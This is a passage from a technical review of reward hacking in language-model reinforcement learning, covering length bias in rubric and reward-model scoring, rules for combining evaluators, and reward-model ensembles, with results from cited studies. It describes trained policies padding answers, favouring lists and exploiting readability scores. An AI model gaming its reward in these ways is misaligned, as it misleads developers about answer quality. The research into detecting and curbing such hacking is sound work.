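| Training | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Weighted sum, extra criterion | 10,600 | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
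| Rewritten groups | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, moderate KL penalty | 4,900 | 30.5 | 48.0 |

Answers of 9,800 characters scored well above answers of 6,800, so length alone can't explain the collapse. But length is still a plausible part of the problem, because the two trained policies whose appropriateness scores (49.3 and 48.0) stayed closest to the untrained model's were also the only two in the table that wrote fewer than 5,000 characters.

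The paper attributes most of the problem to the weighted sum, in which easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of nine general tips. An answer that gives all nine tips but doesn't mention an ambulance earns 18 of the 28 points, while one that only tells the patient to call an ambulance earns 10. In the grouped versions, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group, so extra tips can't make up for a missed critical criterion within the same group.

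Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Mahmoud and colleagues had instead blamed missing criteria, and the table supports their explanation nearly as well. Keeping the weighted sum and adding one criterion, that the answer should stay on the question and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points. This criterion covers almost the same thing as the physician criteria, so part of the improvement comes from that overlap. Combining it with the rewritten groups brought appropriateness to 43.1, still below the untrained model's score.

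For separating bias from completeness, the most useful evidence came before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the weighted-sum reward changed on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 |
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asks for | +22.7 |
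| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Here each edit changes one thing in an otherwise fixed answer, so the cause of any change in reward is clear. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by more than seven points, though it should add little for a patient. When the researchers grouped the same criteria, that edit changed the reward by −0.3. Adding unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, which is odder because strict marking should give it nothing. Either the judge was lenient or the additions happened to satisfy other criteria. The same additions also lowered the pass rate on a separate check for needless material and repetition by 25 percentage points.

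Scores on a general test of appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, the judges disagreed about whether training had improved the answers. When shown pairs of answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it judged consistently, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also marked nearly all of the trained answers it preferred as containing needless or repeated material, so completeness apparently outweighed the extra length in its choices. Whether the longer answers are worse therefore depends partly on how much a reader values completeness.

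### Longer exam answers that scored no higher

A rubric judge may also score longer answers higher because they are better. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) makes this case with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six model configurations (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) answered the questions and then marked one another's answers.

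Within a single question, all six judges tended to score longer answers higher, with typical rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Comparing Sonnet and Luna suggests a weaker length bias than these correlations do alone. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, yet their average scores were similar, at 0.868 and 0.875. Luna's scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 across its effort levels while its answers stayed about the same length. At high effort, Luna outscored Sonnet by 0.055 with answers less than half as long.

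Lin explains the conflict as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Answers that address more of the question tend to be both longer and better, so length and score rise together among answers to the same question. But when one model just writes longer answers than another, the extra length doesn't raise its scores.

The judges could still have had a length bias, because the comparison assumes that the two models' answers were equally good. If Sonnet's were slightly worse and the judges gave a small bonus for length, the averages could still match. No human marked the answers, so no independent measure of quality rules this out. Adding filler to Sonnet's and Luna's answers and marking them again would test for length bias more directly.

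Extra words also have less chance of earning points in the exam setting. Sixteen of the 24 questions had an official answer, and no question had more than four criteria, whereas the medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had about 30. On twelve of the questions, Lin removed the criteria but kept any official answer, and the judges' reliability barely changed (0.880 before, 0.888 after, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable). Without the official answers, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074. So the result applies mainly to judges with a known solution to check answers against.

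Finally, nobody trained the exam writers against these judges. A judge can mark ordinary answers fairly and still have a weakness that a policy would learn to exploit over hundreds of updates, as the policies in the medical experiments could have done.

### Rubric training that made answers shorter

Rubric rewards can also make answers shorter. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed HealthBench's physician-written criteria for health-data tasks into 29 reusable ones. One such task is turning a doctor's notes into a structured record. A language model selected the criteria relevant to each prompt, about 11 or 12 on average. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with GRPO. An answer gained a point for each desirable criterion it met and lost a point for each undesirable one.

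One of the 29 criteria tells the model not to be long, redundant or verbose, and another tells it not to invent clinical information. The table gives the average length of the final answer, without the reasoning that preceded it:

| Training reward | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 |
| Five general qualities | 601 |
| Physicians' criteria for each conversation | 425 |
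| Health-SCORE criteria | 364 |

The longer answers were not worse, at least on HealthBench's original criteria for held-out conversations. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 after training with Health-SCORE, compared with 0.278 after training with a single instruction-following criterion. In one example, a user asked for notes on a child's ear infection in a standard medical format. The original model added examination findings that the notes didn't contain and general advice for the parents. The trained model left both out, and the score rose from −0.25 to 0.82.

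This shows that a rubric reward can rise without answers getting longer, but several things could explain the shortening. Reformatting notes takes less text than advising a worried parent. The training prompts also included the selected criteria, so the model could follow the instruction to be brief as well as learn from the reward for brevity. Training on the physicians' own criteria shortened answers almost as much, so the criterion against verbosity may not account for most of the change. Yang and colleagues did not report a run without that criterion.

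They also warn that shorter answers do not rule out reward hacking. A policy could still learn to use stock phrases or unnecessary disclaimers that easily earn credit from the judge, while neglecting clinically important points that the criteria omit.

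## How two scores become one reward, and when length bias cancels

When a single evaluator supplies the whole reward, any points it gives for length reach the policy in full. A second evaluator can dilute those points. How much it helps depends mostly on its own length bias, but also on the formula that combines the two scores and the scale of each score.

### Averaging two length slopes

Suppose that evaluator i gives an answer the score

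r_i = q + b_i L + e_i

As before, q is quality, L is length in tokens and b_i is the evaluator's length slope, in points per token. The new term, e_i, covers everything else the evaluator gets wrong about that particular answer, such as extra credit for a stock opening phrase. The average of the two scores is

(r₁ + r₂)/2 = q + L(b₁ + b₂)/2 + (e₁ + e₂)/2

Quality comes through undiminished because both evaluators measure it. The length slope becomes the average of the two slopes. The remaining errors partly cancel. If each has variance v² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their average is

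v²(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging the two scores halves the error variance when the errors are independent and leaves three-quarters of it when their correlation ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, averaging does not reduce the variance.

Lower variance leaves the policy less error to exploit. If the errors are unrelated to quality and length, training raises the average error by the errors' variance divided by β, just as it does for quality. With v = 0.1 and β = 0.1, one evaluator's errors add 0.1 points to the reward without improving the answers, while the averaged errors of two independent evaluators add 0.05.

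For length, take the earlier example again, in which one evaluator with a slope of 0.002 made answers 72 tokens longer and lowered their true value by 0.008. Now add a second evaluator with a slope of 0.0004, which makes the average slope 0.0012:

- length rises by 72 × 0.0012 / 0.002 = 43.2 tokens
- quality rises by 0.064 points, as before
- true value changes by 0.064 − 0.0432, or about +0.021, since each extra token still costs readers 0.001 points

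The result depends heavily on the second slope:

| Second evaluator's slope | Average slope | Growth (tokens) | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 72 | −0.008 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 43.2 | +0.021 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 36 | +0.028 |
| −0.002 | 0 | 0 | +0.064 |

Doubling the KL penalty in the one-evaluator example also reduced the growth to 36 tokens, but it halved the quality gain. Adding an unbiased second evaluator reduces the growth to the same 36 tokens and keeps the whole quality gain.

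Averaging in a second evaluator with the same slope as the first leaves the length bias unchanged. Each evaluator's slope has a part that all the evaluators share and a part of its own, and averaging shrinks only the second part, however many evaluators are used. Agreement between evaluators can therefore be misleading. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show a wordy reply that fails to answer the user but still gets an above-average score from every reward model in their group.

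Complete cancellation needs a second evaluator that penalises length about as much as the first rewards it. A reward model trained on harmlessness or an explicit length score might do this. The per-token penalty and reward would also have to stay matched as the answers change, and neither is likely to stay constant over hundreds of extra tokens.

If length were the only concern, the developer in the example would do better to drop the more length-biased evaluator. Training on the other evaluator alone, with its slope of 0.0004, lengthens answers by 14.4 tokens and raises true value by about 0.050. But developers seldom know the slopes in advance, and the evaluator with less length bias may have a different harmful flaw, which averaging would halve. It may also measure quality poorly. If its score reflects only half of each difference in quality, the average contains 0.75q instead of q. Training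 on that average then yields a quality gain of only 0.048, and the improvement in true value falls from 0.021 to 0.005.

### Four rules applied to the same answers

Averaging is only one way to combine scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare it with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

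reward = mean − λ × variance of the scores

With two evaluators, the variance is the square of half the gap between their scores. A fourth possibility is a veto, in which one evaluator's score counts only if the other's reaches a threshold.

Here are four invented answers to one question, each scored out of 10 by a reward model biased towards length and by a separate judge. The penalty uses λ = 0.5. Under the veto, the reward is the reward model's score if the judge's score is at least 5, and zero otherwise.

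| Answer | Reward model | Judge | Mean | Minimum | Mean − penalty | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete, 120 words | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.4 | 6 |
| B: A padded to 400 words | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C: correct, in an unusual format | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| D: fluent but rambling, 450 words | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 8 | 8.4 | 9 |

Under the mean, the padded answer B scores above the group's average of 6.9 and the concise answer A scores below it, so GRPO would make B more likely and A less likely, even though the judge penalized the padding. Coste and colleagues warn that if one evaluator overrates an answer, the policy can still exploit it under the mean. The other three rules put A above the group's average and B below it.

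All three cautious rules treat C, a good answer that the judge misread, about as harshly as the padded one. They don't distinguish between disagreements where one evaluator is too generous and those where the other is too strict. Coste and colleagues also note that the minimum can hurt performance because it is so conservative, though it has the advantage of no setting to tune.

No rule catches D, because both evaluators overrate it.

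Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score, rather than the variance. With only two evaluators, this penalty rule is the same as taking the minimum, because the standard deviation is half the gap between the scores, and the mean minus half the gap is the lower score.

The effect of a veto also depends on which evaluator's score triggers it. If the reward model's score triggered the veto, with the same threshold of 5, none of these answers would be blocked. The reward would then be the judge's score, and A would beat B by 7 to 4.

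Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, used a milder veto in training its language model LongCat-Flash. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes writing tasks in which each answer gets three scores between 0 and 1, one from a rubric, one from a reward model and one for length that favours concise answers. If the rubric score is below 0.5, the reward model's score can't exceed it. An answer with 0.4 from the rubric and 0.9 from the reward model has its 0.9 cut to 0.4, while one with 0.6 from the rubric keeps the 0.9. A similar limit on the length score prevents brevity from making up for failing the task.

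The cautious rules all need scores with a common zero point, but Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores. Suppose the judge in the table gave 10 more points to every answer. The mean would rank the answers as before. But the minimum would always be the reward model's score, the veto would never apply, and the disagreement penalty would be largest for A and D. Under all three rules, the padded answer B would come first. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

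### When one evaluator dominates the sum

Averaging two evaluators' scores requires a common scale, though not a common zero point. Suppose the scores are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.2. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.2²) = 1.02. Its correlation with the first score is 1.0/1.02, or 0.98, and with the second it is 0.2/1.02, or 0.20. The policy then trains almost entirely on the first evaluator. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't fix this imbalance, because it comes after the addition and rescales both contributions equally.

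Two evaluators don't necessarily use the same scale. A rubric score runs from 0 to 1, while a reward model's scores may spread over several points.

In the length example, suppose the evaluator with a slope of 0.0004 reports all its scores at a fifth of their size. The average becomes 0.6q + 0.00104L. To keep the quality gain at 0.064, the developer must lower β to 0.06, and answers then grow by 62.4 tokens instead of 43.2. This removes nearly all the benefit of the second evaluator, and true value rises by only 0.0016.

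Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general formula. For a large group of answers, the correlation between score i and GRPO's advantage is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ_i σ)

where σ_i is the score's standard deviation, σ is that of the total, and X_i is the sum of the score's covariances with the other scores. The covariances can make matters worse. If one score has three times the spread of the other and their correlation is below −1/3, the total correlates *negatively* with the smaller score. Training then pushes that score down.

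Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese. One evaluator was BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a human reference. The other, jReadability, measures how easy Japanese text is to read. On the test texts, jReadability's standard deviation was 2 to 3.5 times BLEURT's. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters each. GPT-4o-mini, a held-out judge, then chose between each trained model's translations and those of the untrained model.

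Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each score before adding:

advantage = Σ (score i − its group mean) / its group standard deviation

Two uncorrelated scores then each have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the advantage. Each cell below gives BLEURT, then jReadability, then the win rate over the untrained model.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.86, 66.0% | 0.69, 0.76, 76.8% |
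| Qwen | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.74, 53.0% | 0.67, 0.67, 88.8% |
| Llama | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.90, 35.6% | 0.66, 0.69, 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy in all three models. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability.

The win rates are harder to interpret. MO-GRPO barely changed Qwen's two scores, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. Evidently the judge's preference depended on something neither score measured. Sarashina also won 66% of its comparisons after ordinary GRPO, despite the fall in BLEURT. No human readers checked the translations.

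In a Chinese version, which used a different readability score, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, GRPO's figure fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% of MO-GRPO with the same penalty. So most of the damage came from one loophole in the readability score, and balancing the two scores mattered much less once the penalty closed it.

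Ichihara and colleagues' last experiment is the closest to the problem of length growth. They paired a reward model known to favour long answers with a score that is highest when an answer is within 10% of a reference text's length. GRPO raised Llama's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO finished at 5.28 and 0.42, almost exactly where the model started. They consider this the right outcome when two scores conflict. But a policy that had learned nothing would score almost the same, and they report no separate measure of quality for this experiment.

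The researchers also prevented the one-sided training by fixing each score's mean and standard deviation in advance, so standardising within each group isn't essential. The imbalance was weaker in larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary GRPO raised readability without lowering BLEURT.

### Separate normalisation and the easier reward

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, propose the same separate normalisation, then normalise again across the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of evaluators. They were addressing a different problem, which is that GRPO can give the same advantages to a win on one evaluator as to a win on both. Suppose there are two answers and two evaluators that each give 0 or 1. In one group, the second answer wins on one evaluator and ties on the other, for totals of 0 and 1. In another group,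 it wins on both, for totals of 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups (using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers). Separate normalisation raises the second group's advantages to ±1.41, so the policy learns more from a win on both evaluators.

Separate normalisation also affects length bias. In the running example, the biased evaluator's scores have a standard deviation of 0.144, compared with 0.084 for the other's, because length bias spreads the scores out. Dividing each evaluator's scores by their own standard deviation therefore reduces the biased evaluator's influence. With β adjusted to keep the same quality gain, answers grow by 35.5 tokens instead of 43.2, and true value rises by 0.028 instead of 0.021. This benefit is incidental, and two evaluators with the same length slope still have that slope after normalisation.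 Normalisation can also magnify tiny differences. If a judge gives 0.80 to three answers and 0.81 to a fourth, that 0.01 difference gains as much influence as a reward model's differences of several points.

Liu, Dong and colleagues included a length limit in their experiments as a requirement for the model to meet, not as a correction for a biased evaluator. They trained reasoning models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all the length points within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness recovered better under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

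Normalisation therefore didn't stop the policy from optimising the easier length reward first. Reducing that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly helped either. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. A veto, which gave the model the length point only if its answer was also correct, worked better.

| Training of the 7B model | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
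|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length point always available | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length point always available | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

On AIME, the veto added about as much accuracy as the change in normalisation. Some of its benefit may come from letting the model write longer on hard problems.

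GDPO's advantage was smaller when another group tested it. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. GDPO's average score on four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. Their own method beat both at every size, scoring 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO. It changes only what GRPO divides by, replacing the variance of the total reward with the sum of the correlations between the rewards. This doesn't change the ranking of answers within a group, so the method can't give a neglected evaluator more influence. In their coding tasks, the size of the updates seems to have mattered more than the balance between rewards.

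An experiment without outside evaluators comes closer to a case where two length biases cancel. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems using two scores computed from the model's own outputs. One score rewarded agreement with the final answers of the model's other attempts, and used alone it made responses longer. The other rewarded confidence in each token, which by itself reduced responses to templates of about 100 tokens. When the researchers added the raw scores, the confidence score dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten. Normalising each score separately made training steadier, but the policy still degenerated around step 240 unless they also penalised the tokens most responsible for the collapse. Opposite effects on length were not enough to prevent the collapse, perhaps because neither score measured whether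 the answers were right.

### Whitening correlated scores

Normalising each evaluator's scores separately doesn't remove correlations between them, so if two evaluators measure nearly the same thing, the combined reward counts it twice. Bai and colleagues try to correct this with *whitening*, which transforms correlated scores into uncorrelated ones. Their method, RDPO, first converts each score to a bell-curve scale that limits the influence of outliers. It then multiplies the scores by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix and adds up the results.

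For two scores of equal variance, whitening does less than the name suggests. If A₁ and A₂ are the normalised scores and ρ is their correlation, the whitened sum is

(A₁ + A₂) / √(1 + ρ)

Adding the two whitened scores gives the ordinary sum divided by a constant, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change. The constant matters only when one batch mixes several tasks, because tasks with strongly correlated evaluators then get smaller updates. Whitening can't remove a length bias that the two evaluators share.

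With three evaluators, whitening can change their relative weights. Suppose a reward model and a rubric judge have a correlation of 0.6, and a length score is uncorrelated with both. Whitening multiplies the first two scores by 1/√1.6, or 0.79, and leaves the length score at full weight. This helps if the correlation arises because both evaluators favour long answers, but it reduces the weight on quality if the correlation arises because both give good writing high scores.

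The same ambiguity affects the measure Bai and colleagues use to judge their method. For two equally weighted scores with correlation ρ, its value is 1/(1 + |ρ|), so any correlation counts as lost information. Two perfect evaluators would correlate completely and get the lowest possible value, 0.5. Two evaluators with opposite errors would also get a reduced value, even though opposite errors cancel best.

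Bai and colleagues first compared the methods on a smaller model, training it on mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing together. RDPO scored 83.6 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 78.6 for GDPO and 76.5 for GRPO. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, however, every method lowered the score, and RDPO lowered it most:

| Training | Arena-Hard creative writing |
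|---|---|
| None | 30.1 |
| GRPO | 26.1 |
| GDPO | 24.0 |
| GDPO with the bell-curve scale | 27.5 |
| GDPO with whitening | 25.2 |
| RDPO (both changes) | 21.5 |

The result reversed with LongCat-Flash itself, where the creative-writing score rose from 70.6 to 82.5 with GRPO and to 89.0 with RDPO. Bai and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they give no answer lengths for either model. They also didn't test GDPO on LongCat-Flash, so their results don't show whether whitening added anything to separate normalisation there.

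## Ensembles of reward models trained on the same data

Averaging two evaluators' scores cancels only the errors on which they differ. The easiest way to get more evaluators is to train one kind of reward model several times on the same preference data, changing only the random seed. The simplest ensembles are built this way, and *RewardUQ* (2026) still describes ensembles as the predominant way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. In experiments, ensembles usually beat a single reward model and delay reward hacking. But their members learn many of the same biases from the shared data, which can include a preference for long answers.

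### Five copies of one reward model

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against reward hacking in language models. Their models were tiny, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. They borrowed a set-up from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. This model can score any number of answers, so the researchers could see when further training starts to make the answers worse.

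The policy, with 1.4 billion parameters, generated two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, scored both answers to determine which was preferred. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels because human annotators disagree at about that rate. They then trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings. Most runs used reward models with 44 million parameters, and others used 7 million or 1.3 billion. The five models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples.

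The researchers first tested the ensemble without training the policy. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy writes n answers and the evaluator picks the highest-scoring one. With n up to 12,500, picking by ensemble raised the final gold score by about 30% over picking by a single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Win rates are easier to interpret, because these percentages depend on where the score's zero lies. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's pick higher than the single model's about 58% of the time under all three combination rules (the mean, the minimum and the disagreement penalty). As n grew, the gold score never declined under the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it eventually declined under the mean when the labels were noisy.

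The ensembles were less successful with PPO, which moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection does. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced the decline in the gold score but didn't prevent it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also held back real improvement.

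Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for disagreement. So the policy trained on the mean moved towards answers that some members overrated.

Some of the sample answers show length hacking. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model wrote about 200 words, mostly restating that the airport is "a major hub". Its answer to another prompt hit the 256-token limit mid-sentence. The policies trained on ensembles answered the airport question in roughly 55 to 115 words, but they weren't more accurate. One put Seattle-Tacoma airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about a dozen miles to the south.

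Ensembles have an easier task in this set-up than they would in real training. Flipping labels at random adds noise, which ensembles average out well, but it doesn't reproduce the biases that human annotators share. The gold model was also trained on human preferences. If it gives extra points for length, the experiment treats length that earns those points as quality and can't count an ensemble member as wrong for rewarding it.

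### Changing the pretraining as well

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They suspected that ensemble members built on the same pretrained model would be too alike, so they pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, with seeds that changed the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A *fine-tuning ensemble* combines five reward models that share a pretrained model, and a *pretraining ensemble* combines five that were each built on a different one.

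The 25 models were nearly interchangeable on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on pairs of summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When one reward model was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, its score for that summary was 2.21 points above its average for a random one. The gain was 89% as large when measured by other reward models from the same pretraining, and only 76% as large when measured by those from a different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the reward model used for selection. A comparison with a model that differed only in its fine-tuning seed would have revealed less than half of this.

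The next table gives win rates over the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model. Each ensemble averages its members' scores. The policy's answer was the best of 64 samples for summaries of Reddit posts and the best of 32 for an assistant's replies.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
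| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles won every comparison, and varying the pretraining seed roughly doubled the gain in most rows. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison for the largest reward models using PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, as the judge. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles to single reward models, but on the assistant's replies the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly.

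Reinforcement learning was a harder test for them. In the runs below, the assistant trained with PPO using the smallest reward models. Each cell gives the larger reward model's average score for the trained policy. The KL penalty gets weaker from top to bottom, so the policy is freer to optimize the reward.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
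| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, it hardly mattered which evaluator supplied the reward. As the penalty weakened, quality began to fall at 0.05 under the single reward model and at 0.025 under both ensembles. At 0.025, the score dropped from 1.50 to 0.04 under the fine-tuning ensemble, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 under the pretraining ensemble, whose members had different pretraining. With larger reward models, quality under the pretraining ensembles didn't decline within the range tested, at least by this judge's scores. PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did, which is a reason to distrust a held-out evaluator trained on the same data as the training evaluators.

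The two studies disagree about the best way to combine scores. Coste and colleagues got their best PPO results from the cautious rules, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between rules, with the mean usually at or near the top. Noise may explain the disagreement. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the cautious rules came out slightly ahead on summaries with the smallest reward models, where the members' scores were probably least reliable. Coste and colleagues used even smaller models and corrupted a quarter of the labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also argues against treating the mean as the one correct rule, because each rule trades off bias and variance differently.

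### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies had drifted far from both the starting policy and the preference data. They found five, and pretraining ensembles prevented none of them.

Summaries from the policy trained on the ensemble became twice as long, and training on the individual members also lengthened them substantially. In the human data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In that policy's summaries, the longest passage copied from the original post also doubled in length, although the human data showed only a slight preference for copying.

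Training made the assistant write more of its replies as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After training, the figure was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. This is odder than the result for summaries, because the data show no preference for lists that the reward models could have exaggerated. The reward models must have learned to favor lists indirectly, perhaps because lists tend to come with another feature that annotators liked.

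In the third task, by contrast, the shared error favored short outputs. The reward models scored news summaries for consistency with their articles, and a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict its article. The policies learned to write shorter summaries and to leave out numbers. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and the pretraining seed made little difference, because every member rewarded these same changes.

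Disagreement between members doesn't help detect such cases. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble estimates uncertainty well for answers close to the line between good and bad in its training data, but underestimates it for answers far from that line. Training moves the policy toward these distant answers, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Adding more reward models to the ensemble doesn't help much either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training on a proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close on the starting model's answers, and uses this to explain why averaging reward models reduces hacking. But averaging reduces only the part of the error that the models don't share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five models leaves 84% of a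 single model's error variance, and adding more can't bring it below 80%.

The same limit appears when the evaluators are language models that judge solutions to school mathematics problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined verdicts of several evaluators had a smoother reward curve than one trained on a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first in both cases, but late in training it fell while the reward kept rising. The policy trained on several evaluators had apparently found tricks that worked on all of them.

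Some methods use disagreement to search for flaws before training begins, and they have the same blind spot. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe Adv-RM, which searches for answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores low, then retrains the first model to reject them. They acknowledge that the search can miss a bad answer if all the reward models wrongly rate it as good. It can therefore miss padded answers when every reward model overrates the padding.

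### An averaged ensemble on a length task

A more recent experiment had more favorable results for ensembles on length. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a task chosen to provoke length hacking. One baseline used the average of several independently trained reward models. Each cell gives the average answer length in tokens, then ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference summary in the same order.

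| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 148, 21.4 | 142, 22.8 | 138, 23.2 |
| Single reward model | 346, 23.3 | 341, 24.1 | 331, 24.5 |
| Single reward model, KL penalty | 271, 22.7 | 261, 23.5 | 254, 23.9 |
| Averaged ensemble | 221, 23.2 | 219, 23.6 | 214, 23.7 |
| InFoRM | 211, 23.1 | 206, 23.9 | 201, 24.3 |
| Adv-RM | 206, 23.5 | 198, 24.1 | 193, 24.6 |
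| ODIN | 198, 23.6 | 192, 24.3 | 191, 24.4 |
| Retrained reward model | 191, 23.4 | 184, 23.8 | 179, 24.1 |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 168, 24.2 | 157, 25.0 | 159, 25.2 |

InFoRM limits how much information the reward model can use, and ODIN gives length its own output to separate it from quality. The last two rows are for the new method, which is explained below.

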